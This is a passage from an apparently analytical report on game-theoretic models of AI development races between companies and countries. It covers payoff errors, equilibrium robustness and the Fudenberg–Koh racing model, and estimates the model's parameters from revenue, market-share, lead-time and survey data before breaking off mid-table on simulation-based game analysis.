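The equilibrium probability of racing is highly sensitive to payoff errors because it depends on small differences between large payoffs. If every payoff in the symmetric game can be wrong by up to 0.5, the probability can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and if the errors can reach 1, anywhere from 0 to 0.8. An error in a parameter has a similar effect. As country 1's value for first place rises from 90 to 115, with everything else fixed, country 2's equilibrium probability of racing rises from 0 to 1. An estimate of that value accurate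 only to within about 12 percent would therefore leave country 2's probability of racing almost completely undetermined.

Even when the payoffs are correct, a small error in a country's expectations about its rival can change its best choice. In *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, Sun and Guo (2026) hold the payoffs and the predicted behaviour fixed and test whether the prediction remains a best reply when players are slightly wrong about how common each action is. Their simplest example is hawk-dove, another name for chicken. In the game above, a country strictly prefers to hold back if it puts its rival's probability of racing at 0.41, and to race if it puts it at 0.39. Sun and Guo prove that, outside special cases such as exact ties, no mixed equilibrium of an ordinary payoff table passes their test.

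By a well-known argument, a mixed equilibrium can describe governments that don't choose at random. If each country's payoffs fluctuate slightly for reasons its rival can't see, such as a change of mood in the cabinet, each country can make a definite choice on any given day and still look random from outside. As the fluctuations shrink, the frequencies of its actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium. But this doesn't correct errors in the modeller's payoffs. If the modeller wrote 72 where the true value was 74, the version of the game with fluctuations would also have the wrong frequencies.

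### A bound on regret

However far the equilibrium moves, a player can lose only a limited amount by following the wrong one. If no payoff in the assumed table is wrong by more than e, the bound described earlier limits each player's true regret at an equilibrium of that table to 2e. This is because staying may look up to e better than it is, and switching up to e worse. The bound also covers mixed strategies, since an expected payoff is a weighted average of table entries and is therefore also wrong by at most e.

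*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) proves a stronger form of this result for two players, along with its converse. A set of strategies is *well supported* at 2e if every action that a player uses with positive probability has a payoff within 2e of that player's best action. Every equilibrium of the assumed game has this property in the true game. Conversely, any set of strategies that is well supported at 2e in a game is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs all lie within e of the original payoffs.

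The converse is useful when payoffs have error bars. In the 5 percent game, both countries holding back has a regret of 2, because each could get 72 instead of 70 by deviating. It must therefore be an exact equilibrium of some table whose payoffs are within 1 of the assumed ones. Replacing both the 72 and the 70 with 71 gives such a table. A modeller who accepts that these payoffs could be off by 1 can't rule out mutual restraint as an equilibrium.

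The bound allows for the worst case, in which the errors in the two payoffs being compared have opposite signs. Real errors are often correlated. If the modeller assumes a risk of 7 percent and the truth is 5 percent, three of the four payoffs are wrong by 4, so the bound on regret is 8. But mutual restraint, an equilibrium of the assumed game, has a true regret of only 2. Mutual racing has no regret, because the error in c affects both of the payoffs that a country compares when its rival races. Regret depends on the error in the difference between two payoffs for the same move by the rival, and a modeller can sometimes know that difference much better than either payoff.

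### Low regret does not mean similar behaviour

Mutual restraint in the 5 percent game has a regret of 2, which is small for payoffs that run from 48 to 72. But the only equilibrium is for both countries to race, which leaves each 10 worse off than under mutual restraint. Regret measures what a player could gain by switching alone, so it can be small even if everyone's payoffs would change a lot when both switch.

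In an example from Balcan and Braverman, each player has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth slightly less, whatever the other player does. In the only equilibrium, both players always choose the good action. If the bad action is worse by 0.01, a player who chooses it half the time has a regret of only 0.005. An analyst who accepted that regret as small could mispredict half of the players' actions. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns more generally that a low-regret set of strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium.

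For this reason, Balcan and Braverman also define a game as stable if small changes to its payoffs never produce an equilibrium far from all the original ones. They argue that without this stability, analysing the assumed game is meaningless for predicting behaviour in the real one. The 5 percent game is stable for errors below 1 and unstable for larger ones. Regret alone is enough for an adviser who only wants to ensure that a client loses little by following a recommendation, but someone forecasting whether countries will race also needs stability.

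### Strict and essential equilibria

Some equilibria do not move when the payoffs contain small errors. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, call an equilibrium *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others (apart from strategies that make no difference to anyone's payoff). Every player would then lose something by switching, so by the argument behind the 2e bound, the equilibrium survives as long as every error is smaller than half the smallest such loss.

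| Game | Equilibrium | Smallest loss from switching | Survives errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, prisoner's dilemma | Both race | 12 | 6 |
| 7% risk, stag hunt | Both race | 12 | 6 |
| 7% risk, stag hunt | Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | One races, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |

Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, but mutual racing can withstand payoff errors six times as large as mutual restraint can. Calling an equilibrium strict is therefore informative only alongside the amount a player would lose by deviating. Strict equilibria also pass Sun and Guo's test, and it is easy to calculate how much doubt about the rival each one can withstand. In the 7 percent game, racing is the best reply if the probability that the rival holds back is below 86 percent, and holding back is the best reply if it is above that.

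A weaker property is enough if the modeller can tolerate small movements in the equilibrium. An equilibrium is *essential* if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl (2018), in *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs*, credit Wu and Jiang with showing in 1962 that all equilibria are essential in almost every game with a fixed, finite set of actions. The mixed equilibrium in chicken is essential, so a sufficiently small error in the payoffs moves its probabilities only a little. But the error may have to be very small, as the step from 72 to 74 showed.

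The exceptions lie on the boundaries between game classes. If the added risk is exactly 6 percent, a country gets 70 whether it races alone or both hold back. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, since neither country gains by switching, but it is not essential, because adding 0.01 to the payoff for racing alone removes it and leaves no equilibrium nearby. If the 0.01 is added to the payoff for mutual restraint instead, the equilibrium becomes strict. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a small bonus of this kind can make any pure equilibrium strict. They conclude that an analyst who is unsure of the payoffs should hesitate to reject an equilibrium just because it looks fragile in the game as written.

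### Choosing between several equilibria

A stag hunt has two pure equilibria even when the payoffs are correct, so a modeller who wants one prediction needs a further argument. One argument is that players will choose the equilibrium they both prefer, which is mutual restraint. Another is *risk dominance*, which in a symmetric two-by-two game favours the action that is better against a rival equally likely to take either action. In the RAND form, holding back is better only if the rival holds back with a probability above 12/c. This threshold is 86 percent when the added risk is 7 percent, 60 percent when it is 10 percent, and 50 percent when it is 12 percent. Risk dominance therefore favours racing until the added risk reaches 12 percent, twice the level at which mutual restraint first becomes an equilibrium.

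Both arguments assume that the payoffs are *common knowledge*, which means that each player knows them, knows that the rival knows them, knows that the rival knows that they know them, and so on without end. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) ask what happens if this assumption fails slightly. Their main illustration is Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, whose logic also applies to the running example.

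Suppose the added risk is 10 percent, so c = 20. Holding back then gains a country 8 if its rival holds back and loses it 12 if its rival races. At first, both countries thought the risk equally likely to be 5 or 10 percent. Country 1 then learned which it was. If the risk is 10 percent, its computers automatically send country 2 a message, country 2's computers confirm receipt, country 1's computers confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

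- If the risk is 5 percent, country 1 races, because racing is dominant.
- If country 2 hears nothing, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is 5 percent and country 1 is racing. By holding back it would gain at most 8 with probability one third and lose 12 with probability two thirds. It races.
- If country 1 knows the risk is 10 percent but gets no confirmation, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its message got lost. In that case country 2 has heard nothing and will race, so country 1 faces the same odds and races as well.

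The same reasoning applies after each later message. Both countries still race after twenty messages, even though both know that the risk is 10 percent, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels.

With everything else unchanged, the countries could have started with a different alternative in mind. Rather than a 5 percent risk, they could have thought it possible that *each* racer adds 10 percentage points. If each racer does add that much, holding back gains a country 8 whatever its rival does. If country 2 hears nothing, it expects holding back to gain it 8 with probability two thirds and to lose it at most 12 with probability one third, so it holds back. This reasoning also repeats at every level, so both countries hold back however many messages get through.

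An analyst who interviewed both governments would find the same beliefs in the two stories, even though the outcomes are opposite: the risk is 10 percent, the other side knows it, and the other side knows that we know. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this problem is general. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about a rival who also reasons this way. For any rationalizable action, they construct beliefs almost identical to the original ones under which it is the *only* rationalizable action, and it remains the only one after further small changes. A rule for choosing among equilibria can therefore give a robust answer only if that answer already holds for every rationalizable strategy.

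In the prisoner's dilemma only racing is rationalizable, so the prediction that both countries race is robust in their sense. In the stag hunt and in chicken both actions are rationalizable, so no prediction about what either country will do is robust, even when the equilibrium is strict. Strictness protects an equilibrium against small errors in payoffs that everyone knows, but in the e-mail game the players give some weight, or suspect that their rival gives some weight, to very different payoffs.

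### How much doubt is reasonable?

One objection to this test is that it allows too many doubts. The theorem requires that every action be dominant under some payoffs the players consider possible. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this means dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is more than many settings call for. For example, if both countries take the form of the RAND table for granted and doubt only the size of c, racing is always the best reply to racing, so holding back is never dominant. Doubts about c can then eliminate mutual restraint, as in the first e-mail story, but they cannot eliminate mutual racing.

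Kajii and Morris use a narrower test, which counts a model as close to the original only if the alternative payoffs were improbable from the start. The e-mail stories fail this test because the alternative payoffs had a probability of one half. Weinstein and Yildiz explain that in the e-mail game some models that pass the narrower test still select the risk-dominant outcome, which is racing at an added risk of 10 percent, but none selects the other outcome. They consider the test appropriate when there was a real earlier stage at which the players shared the same probabilities, and they think many situations have no such stage. Such a stage is hard to identify for two governments whose views of AI risk developed separately.

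Even small, natural doubts about the payoffs can lead to either equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme showed that if each player sees the payoffs with a slight private error, only the risk-dominant action is rationalizable. Morris and Shin added a public signal and showed that, depending on the signal, either action can become the only rationalizable one. Published evidence about the danger of AI could be such a signal, since each government knows that the other has read it.

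Doubts about payoffs can also make a threat credible. Suppose country 1 moves first, and country 2 threatens to sabotage its project if it races. Each country gets 70 if country 1 holds back and 50 if country 2 sabotages the project. If country 2 lets the project continue, country 1 gets 80 and country 2 gets 60. Country 2 prefers 60 to 50, so the usual refinements rule out the threat, and the predicted outcome is that country 1 races. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the project is far more harmful to country 2 than it looks, and only country 1 knows whether it is. If it is, country 2 gets 20 by letting the project continue and 50 by sabotaging it, while country 1 gets 75 from racing even if the project is sabotaged. There is then a strict equilibrium in which country 1 races only in this rare case, so country 2 infers from any race that the rare case has occurred, and sabotages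 the project. The threat therefore deters country 1 in the other 99 percent of cases, and this equilibrium exists for any probability of the rare case above zero.

This example follows a construction by Fudenberg and colleagues, who also point out that it assumes country 1 knows something about *country 2's* payoffs. If each country had independent private information about its own payoffs only, country 2 would learn nothing from an unexpected race about what sabotage is worth to it, and the threat would be empty again. A claim about deterrence between AI powers can therefore depend on which country knows more about the harm, and a payoff table that treats payoffs as known leaves this out.

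### Missing players and missing actions

The bounds above assume that the table has the right rows and columns. No comparable bound limits how far the equilibrium can change when the table leaves out a player or an action. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) takes it as an axiom that a selection rule's solution should stay the same when irrelevant strategies or players are added, but in applied work it is hard to know which ones are irrelevant.

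In a one-player example from Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl, the player picks a number from 0 to 1 and gets a payoff of 1 for choosing exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Removing 1 and the numbers just below it hardly changes the set of actions, but it removes the only action with a positive payoff. They argue that the shortened game should not count as close to the original, however small the removed interval is.

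Leaving a player out of the RAND table can have a similar effect. Suppose a third developer races whatever the others do, and has no real chance of coming first but creates the full danger. Countries 1 and 2 then each lose c even if both hold back. With a 7 percent risk, each gets 56 if both hold back, 68 for racing alone, 56 if both race and 44 for holding back alone. The game is no longer a stag hunt, because racing is dominant at any value of c, and the two countries do no better by both holding back than by both racing. If each racer adds its own danger, however, the third developer causes the same loss whatever the other two do, so it doesn't affect their choices. If each racer adds 7 percentage points of risk, holding back remains dominant. The effect of omitting a rival therefore depends, as before, on how the danger grows with the number of racers, which has not been measured.

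Missing actions can make a model too pessimistic. Abraham and colleagues recommend verification, because countries can sustain cooperation more easily if each can show that it is cooperating, but their table has no action for it. We can add one to the 5 percent prisoner's dilemma by letting each country sign an inspected agreement, under which it holds back if the other country signs too and races otherwise. Inspections lower each signatory's payoff by 1, so each gets 69 if both sign. A country that refuses to sign and races instead gets 60, because its rival will race as well. Mutual signing is therefore a strict equilibrium, even though the original four payoffs are unchanged.

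The new action adds a parameter, the chance of catching a country that signs and then races in secret. An undetected cheat gets 71, and a detected one gets 59 if its rival can respond in time to restore an even race. In that case, honouring the agreement is better whenever the chance of detection is above one in six. If the rival learns of the cheating too late to catch up, detection alone does not deter cheating, and the two countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

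## Which parts of the payoffs can be measured directly?

Measuring a payoff is most useful when a model shows how large the payoff must be to change the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh provide such a model for two AI companies. They divide a company's payoff into its gain from its own progress, its loss from its rival's progress, and its potential loss in a disaster. There are now data on some of these parts.

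### A model with two cutoffs

Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. If time is in years, one unit of capability is what a firm achieves in a year of racing. A firm's profit is exp(αA − βA′), rising at rate α with its own capability A and falling at rate β with its rival's, A′. When the firms advance together, both their profits grow at rate α − β, since α is larger than β. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

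A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparedness. It rises at speed g, which is between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever. The probability of disaster per unit of time is the *hazard*, which may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

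*Pacing* means that two level firms at the threshold both advance at speed g, which carries no risk. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effective hazard determines which of the two patterns is an equilibrium:

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
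| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Suppose a year of joint racing multiplies profit by M, while a year of joint pacing multiplies it by only M^g but both firms are sure to survive. With a constant hazard, pacing is better if the probability of surviving a year of racing is below M^g/M, and taking logarithms gives the cutoff for the hazard. When the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer joint racing, so the game is closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma.

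The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress lowers the leader's payoff by β whether or not the leader slows down, so β doesn't affect the comparison. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. A firm that is behind can't reduce the risk, because the risk depends on the more capable firm.

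Between the cutoffs, each firm will pace if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. Pacing lowers its payoff by only 1.5 percent (own arithmetic), but that difference is enough to sustain the racing equilibrium.

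### How fast does revenue grow when everyone races?

The closest observable quantity to α − β is the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue, since one company's own growth can come at the other's expense. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. These figures are approximate, partly because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its share.

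The next table converts growth rates into lower cutoffs, assuming that g is 0.5, that both companies were racing and that profit grows as fast as revenue (own arithmetic). The growth rate in the first row is typical of the mature technology companies that You and Bye use for comparison.

| Yearly growth | α − β | Lower cutoff | Equivalent chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
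| 3.1 times (2024) | 1.13 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 4.7 times (2025) | 1.55 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 7.5 times (2026 so far) | 2.01 | 1.01 | 63% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 1.15 | 68% |

Taken literally, recent growth would make racing the only equilibrium unless the companies expected a disaster within a year or two.

Another way to estimate the effect of capability is to relate revenue to test results. The AI Futures Project does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its August 2026 forecast update, it finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Epoch AI, which produces the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures imply revenue growth of about 8.6 times a year, or an α − β of 2.15 (own arithmetic).

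This doesn't establish that capability caused the growth, because both series rose steadily over the same years, as did the number of people who had heard of the products. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if capabilities stop improving, because more customers would adopt the existing models. A firm that paused would keep that part of its growth, so α shouldn't include it. The AI Futures Project notes that its fit also leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers. The project expects growth to slow to between five and seven times a year.

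### Why current growth cannot be entered as permanent

The model requires r to be greater than α − β, because otherwise the value of racing forever without a disaster would be infinite. If revenue grows tenfold every year, r must exceed 2.3, so a firm values a dollar of profit next year at less than ten cents today. Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations set r at 3, which makes that dollar worth five cents today. A company with an ordinary discount rate, such as 10 percent, fits the model only if α − β is below 0.1. The lower cutoff is then below 0.05 when g is 0.5, far below the 1.15 in the table.

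A temporary boom is more realistic. Suppose racing raises each firm's profit tenfold in one year, after which further development adds nothing and both firms stop. Pacing at half speed achieves the same increase in two years. If the firms race, they face a constant hazard until safety catches up at the end of the second year. The table shows the hazard above which joint pacing is better than joint racing (own calculation with invented values).

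| Total growth in profit | Discount rate | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, after one year of racing | 10% | 3.1% |
| Tenfold, after one year of racing | 20% | 6.4% |
| Hundredfold, after two years of racing | 10% | 4.2% |

These hazards are much lower than before because racing now brings the same profits only a year or two earlier, while a disaster would destroy all of them. The growth rate, which has the best data, has little effect on the result. Doubling the discount rate doubles the cutoff. If the firms kept racing after the boom to win each other's customers, the danger would never end, and the cutoff would fall from 3.1 percent to 0.6 percent.

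### From revenue to profit

Anthropic's IPO prospectus reported revenue of about $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of the loss to a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months. A modeller who took "profit" from the accounts could therefore get a large negative number or a small positive one. The cash flow is closer to profit in the model, because the revaluation of the bonds reflects a higher share price rather than the cost of running the company.

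Development is free in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but real developers pay a great deal for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company agreed to spend about $3.1 billion a month with a single supplier once all the capacity is available. That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice the company's half-year revenue (own arithmetic). Some of this capacity serves customers and would be needed at any pace of development, so the relevant cost is only the part that a slower pace would save. Any such saving makes racing less attractive.

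A company's market value is in principle a better measure than its yearly profit, because it covers all expected future profits. CNA reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. But a valuation combines the parts of the payoff into one number, so it can't be used to measure them separately. If the firms race forever under a constant hazard, the ratio of value to current profit is 1/(r + hazard − (α − β)). Investors who expect fast growth and a high risk of disaster could therefore set the same price as investors who expect slow growth and no risk.

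### What does a rival's advance cost?

Most evidence on β comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how the use of existing models changed when a new one came out. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older versions, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate fall in the use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes the same pattern and suggests that switching may be expensive or that the products may differ in ways that matter to users.

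This suggests β is small, at least in the weeks after a release. A rival can also take customers who would otherwise have arrived later, and a study of single releases would miss that. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers a longer period. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the four largest US developers' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent, while their traffic grew nearly fortyfold.

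These figures give a rough range for β (own arithmetic). If the rivals' growth came entirely from uses the four companies would never have served, the four lost no traffic to them and β is zero. If total traffic would have been the same without the rivals' progress, the four would have had 2.8 times as much traffic in July 2026, which implies a β of about 0.7 a year. The effect on revenue was probably smaller, since Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores.

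Prices offer another way to estimate β, because a rival that improves its model at the same price in effect offers a discount. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates how customers responded to prices over 27 weeks. It sorts models into products by company and tier, such as flagship or budget, and allows products to compete more closely within the open and closed groups than between them. When one product's price rises by 1 percent, the use of another product in its group rises by 0.126 percent on average, and the use of a product in the other group by 0.008 percent.

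To apply this to capability, we need to know what an improvement is worth in money. Demirer and colleagues find that each additional point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score, is associated with a 3.9 percent higher price. A ten-point improvement is then equivalent to a price cut of about 32 percent, which would reduce the use of a competitor in the same group by about 5 percent and of one in the other group by about 0.3 percent (own arithmetic).

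This calculation is too rough to rely on heavily. The 3.9 percent describes how posted prices vary with test scores, and customers' willingness to pay might be higher or lower. Test scores also explain only 10 percent of the variation in prices. Demirer and colleagues warn that a step from 20 to 21 on the index need not have the same economic value as a step from 60 to 61. Because OpenRouter covers only part of the market, Lisk had to assume the market's total size, which he set at twice the observed use. If it is three times the observed use, his model gives the implausible result that higher prices attract customers.

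Estimates of how a product's use responds to its own price also differ widely. A 10 percent price cut goes with 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use in *State of AI* (2026), about 8 percent more in Lisk's preferred estimate, and slightly more than 10 percent more in Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate. The first estimate comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more, which hides part of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues instead compare companies that host the same model at different prices.

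If Lisk's figure is right, developers could increase their revenue by raising prices. He suggests they may be keeping prices low to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. In that case, a customer is worth more to developers than they currently earn from that customer, and most of the payoff from a larger market share comes later.

### How long does a lead last?

Leads at the top of the benchmarks have been short. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI's o1 held first place for 104 days from December 2024, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it by two points. OpenAI's o3 retook the lead 16 days later. At 14 points a year, two points is about seven weeks of progress (own arithmetic). The error ranges of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, so Google may not have led at all. The gap between the United States and China is larger, about seven months on the same index according to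 the AI Futures Project.

Companies also lose commercial leads quickly. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter traffic at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been on the market in February.

A short lead can still be valuable if customers stay. Fradkin's early study *Demand for LLMs* (2025) described using several models at once as common. Demirer and colleagues later found, using data on individual firms, that more than half relied on a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one model. New customers are less loyal. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 6 to 13 percent of new accounts at five leading providers were still active in the twelfth week.

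In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns exp((α + β) × lead) times as much as the follower. We could therefore estimate α + β from data on revenues and leads, and α − β from growth, which would determine both parameters. We can try this for the United States and China. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and You and Bye put every Chinese developer below $1 billion. With a lead of seven months, α + β is at least 3.8. Combined with 2025 growth, this gives a β of at least 1.1 (own arithmetic), whereas the market share data gave a β of at most 0.7.

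The discrepancy is probably because revenue depends on much more than capability. Chinese companies give many of their models away and face different customers at home. If g is 0.5, the upper cutoff would be about 1.3 using the US-China figures and between 0.8 and 1.1 using the market shares. This range is narrow only because both calculations use the same starting growth rate, which can't last.

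### Hidden progress

A developer can also lead in secret. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A new capability earns profit and creates risk only after the same delay. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed during the delay and keep the lead it gains. Pacing can therefore fail even when both firms prefer it to racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

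With the values from the earlier illustration (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3) and a constant hazard, the longest delay at which pacing survives is about seven months for a hazard of 0.9 and about one month for a hazard of 0.6 (own calculation). The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview to February 24, 2026, six weeks before the April 7 date it gives for the model itself. Pacing would survive a six-week delay at a hazard of 0.9 but not at 0.6.

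This delay is one of the few parameters that outsiders could measure accurately, because companies record when they start using a model internally. But the true delay is longer than six weeks, because a company learns a good deal about a model before training ends. Fudenberg and Koh note that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the delay.

### The cost of safety work

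Safety work can make a product worse, make it more expensive, or delay it. Companies sometimes publish measurements of the first two effects. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a set of filters against dangerous requests increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7 percent and led the model to refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. Such figures apply to one safeguard on one model, and engineers can often reduce these effects later.

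In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety lowers a company's payoff only through delay, and the size of the loss depends on how fast revenue grows. If revenue triples every year when all companies advance together, a one-month pause by all of them leaves each with 9 percent less revenue at any later date than it would have had without the pause, as long as growth continues (own arithmetic). At 22 percent annual growth, the loss is under 2 percent. A company that pauses alone loses more, because its rival's progress continues to lower its profit while its own progress stops. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

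How long companies would have to wait depends on g, which no one has measured. There is no index of safety progress to compare with the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to CNA, Anthropic's prospectus warns that using AI in its own research may cause capabilities to advance faster than its safety work. This implies that g is below 1 but gives no value. If profit triples every year, the lower cutoff is 0.88 when g is 0.2 and 0.11 when g is 0.9 (own arithmetic), so the cutoff can vary eightfold depending on g alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for some hazards no matter how close faster safety work brings g to 1.

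### The probability and size of a catastrophe

For a firm that cares only about profit, the loss from a catastrophe is the value of the firm's future profits, so it needs no separate measurement. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. No AI catastrophe of the relevant kind has happened, so modellers have no observed frequency to use and turn to surveys.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest of the surveys behind the figures that Roussel and colleagues cite. In 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked different respondents slightly different questions. The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10 percent when the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. The second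 event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the change in wording doubled the median answer.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. They earned that record on questions that resolved within a few years, so it's weak evidence about which group is right.

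Survey answers also have to be converted before they can go into a model. They give a total probability, while Fudenberg and Koh's hazard is a rate per year that applies only while capabilities are ahead of safety. If the whole risk falls within ten such years, a total of 5 percent means a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, 10 percent means 1.1 percent, and 31 percent, the highest figure Roussel and colleagues cite, means 3.7 percent (own arithmetic). All three hazards are far below the cutoffs based on permanent growth. In the temporary tenfold boom with a discount rate of 10 percent, the cutoff is 3.1 percent, and only the highest hazard is above it. If the companies never stop racing, that cutoff is 0.6 percent, and two of the three are above it.

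Surveys measure beliefs, not frequencies. Perceived payoffs depend on the beliefs of the people who decide, and most of the surveyed researchers don't set the pace of development at a leading company. The prospectus is closer to the decision-makers, and the Hindustan Times quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the warning includes no probability, and companies have a legal reason to list every risk that investors might later complain about. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the danger.

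Financial market data can be used as a different check. MIT FutureTech summarizes an argument by Basil Halperin and co-authors that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, because people have less reason to save in both cases. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell after major model releases, in data up to September 2025, so investors apparently did not see those releases as bringing either outcome closer. Even a rise would not have shown which outcome investors expected, and a model of a race needs a separate probability for each.

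### Payoffs without a market price

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The lead between countries can be measured just as well as the lead between companies, but a state has no AI revenue to use as a measure of profit. Part of the prize for a state is economic. If AI adds 2 percent a year to a country's output, a country seven months ahead produces about 1.2 percent more than it would if it were level with its rival. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is about $350 billion a year (own arithmetic with an invented growth rate).

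Security may be the larger part of the payoff. A government might value a lead because it prevents the rival from gaining a decisive military advantage, and no one buys or sells that protection. Defence budgets show what governments pay for security in general, but not what they would pay to be seven months ahead in AI. There is therefore no reliable value for the difference between A and B in the RAND model, on which the first-mover margin depends.

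The loss from a catastrophe comes closer to having an official price than the prize does. US regulators value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At $10 million per death, a 1 percent risk of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion, slightly more than a year of the country's output (own arithmetic). Regulators base this value on people's choices about small risks to themselves, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs, so it may not apply to the death of a whole population. A government that plans only as far as the next election may also give such a loss much less weight than its regulators would.

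## How are payoffs estimated by running simulations?

A modeller with good data on revenue, leads and delays still has to work out what each developer would get if one raced while the other held back. That depends on how these factors interact over several years, and the formulas soon become too complicated to solve on paper. The modeller can instead estimate the payoffs with a simulator, a program that plays out the competition step by step. Researchers call this method *empirical game-theoretic analysis* because it builds and solves an empirical game, the kind of table of averages introduced in the first section.

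### From a simulator to an equilibrium

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Run the simulator many times on every combination of strategies.
3. Average each player's payoffs for each combination and enter the averages in a table.
4. Find the equilibria of the table.
5. Search for a new strategy that would do better against an equilibrium than the strategies already in the table.
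6. Add it to the table and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no strategy that gains more than a small amount.

In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald illustrate the first four steps with an auction. Three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another, and the winner of each good pays what it bid. A full strategy would specify a bid for every possible history of earlier sales, but the simulation allows only three strategies, bidding 30, 50 or 70 percent of the value the next good would add to the goods already won. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only ten of the 27 possible combinations of strategies are distinct, and the simulation ran each of the ten 10,000 times. The table shows part of the results, with one bidder's average payoff in each cell.

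| Own bid | Both others bid 30% | Both others bid 50% | Both others bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **50%** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
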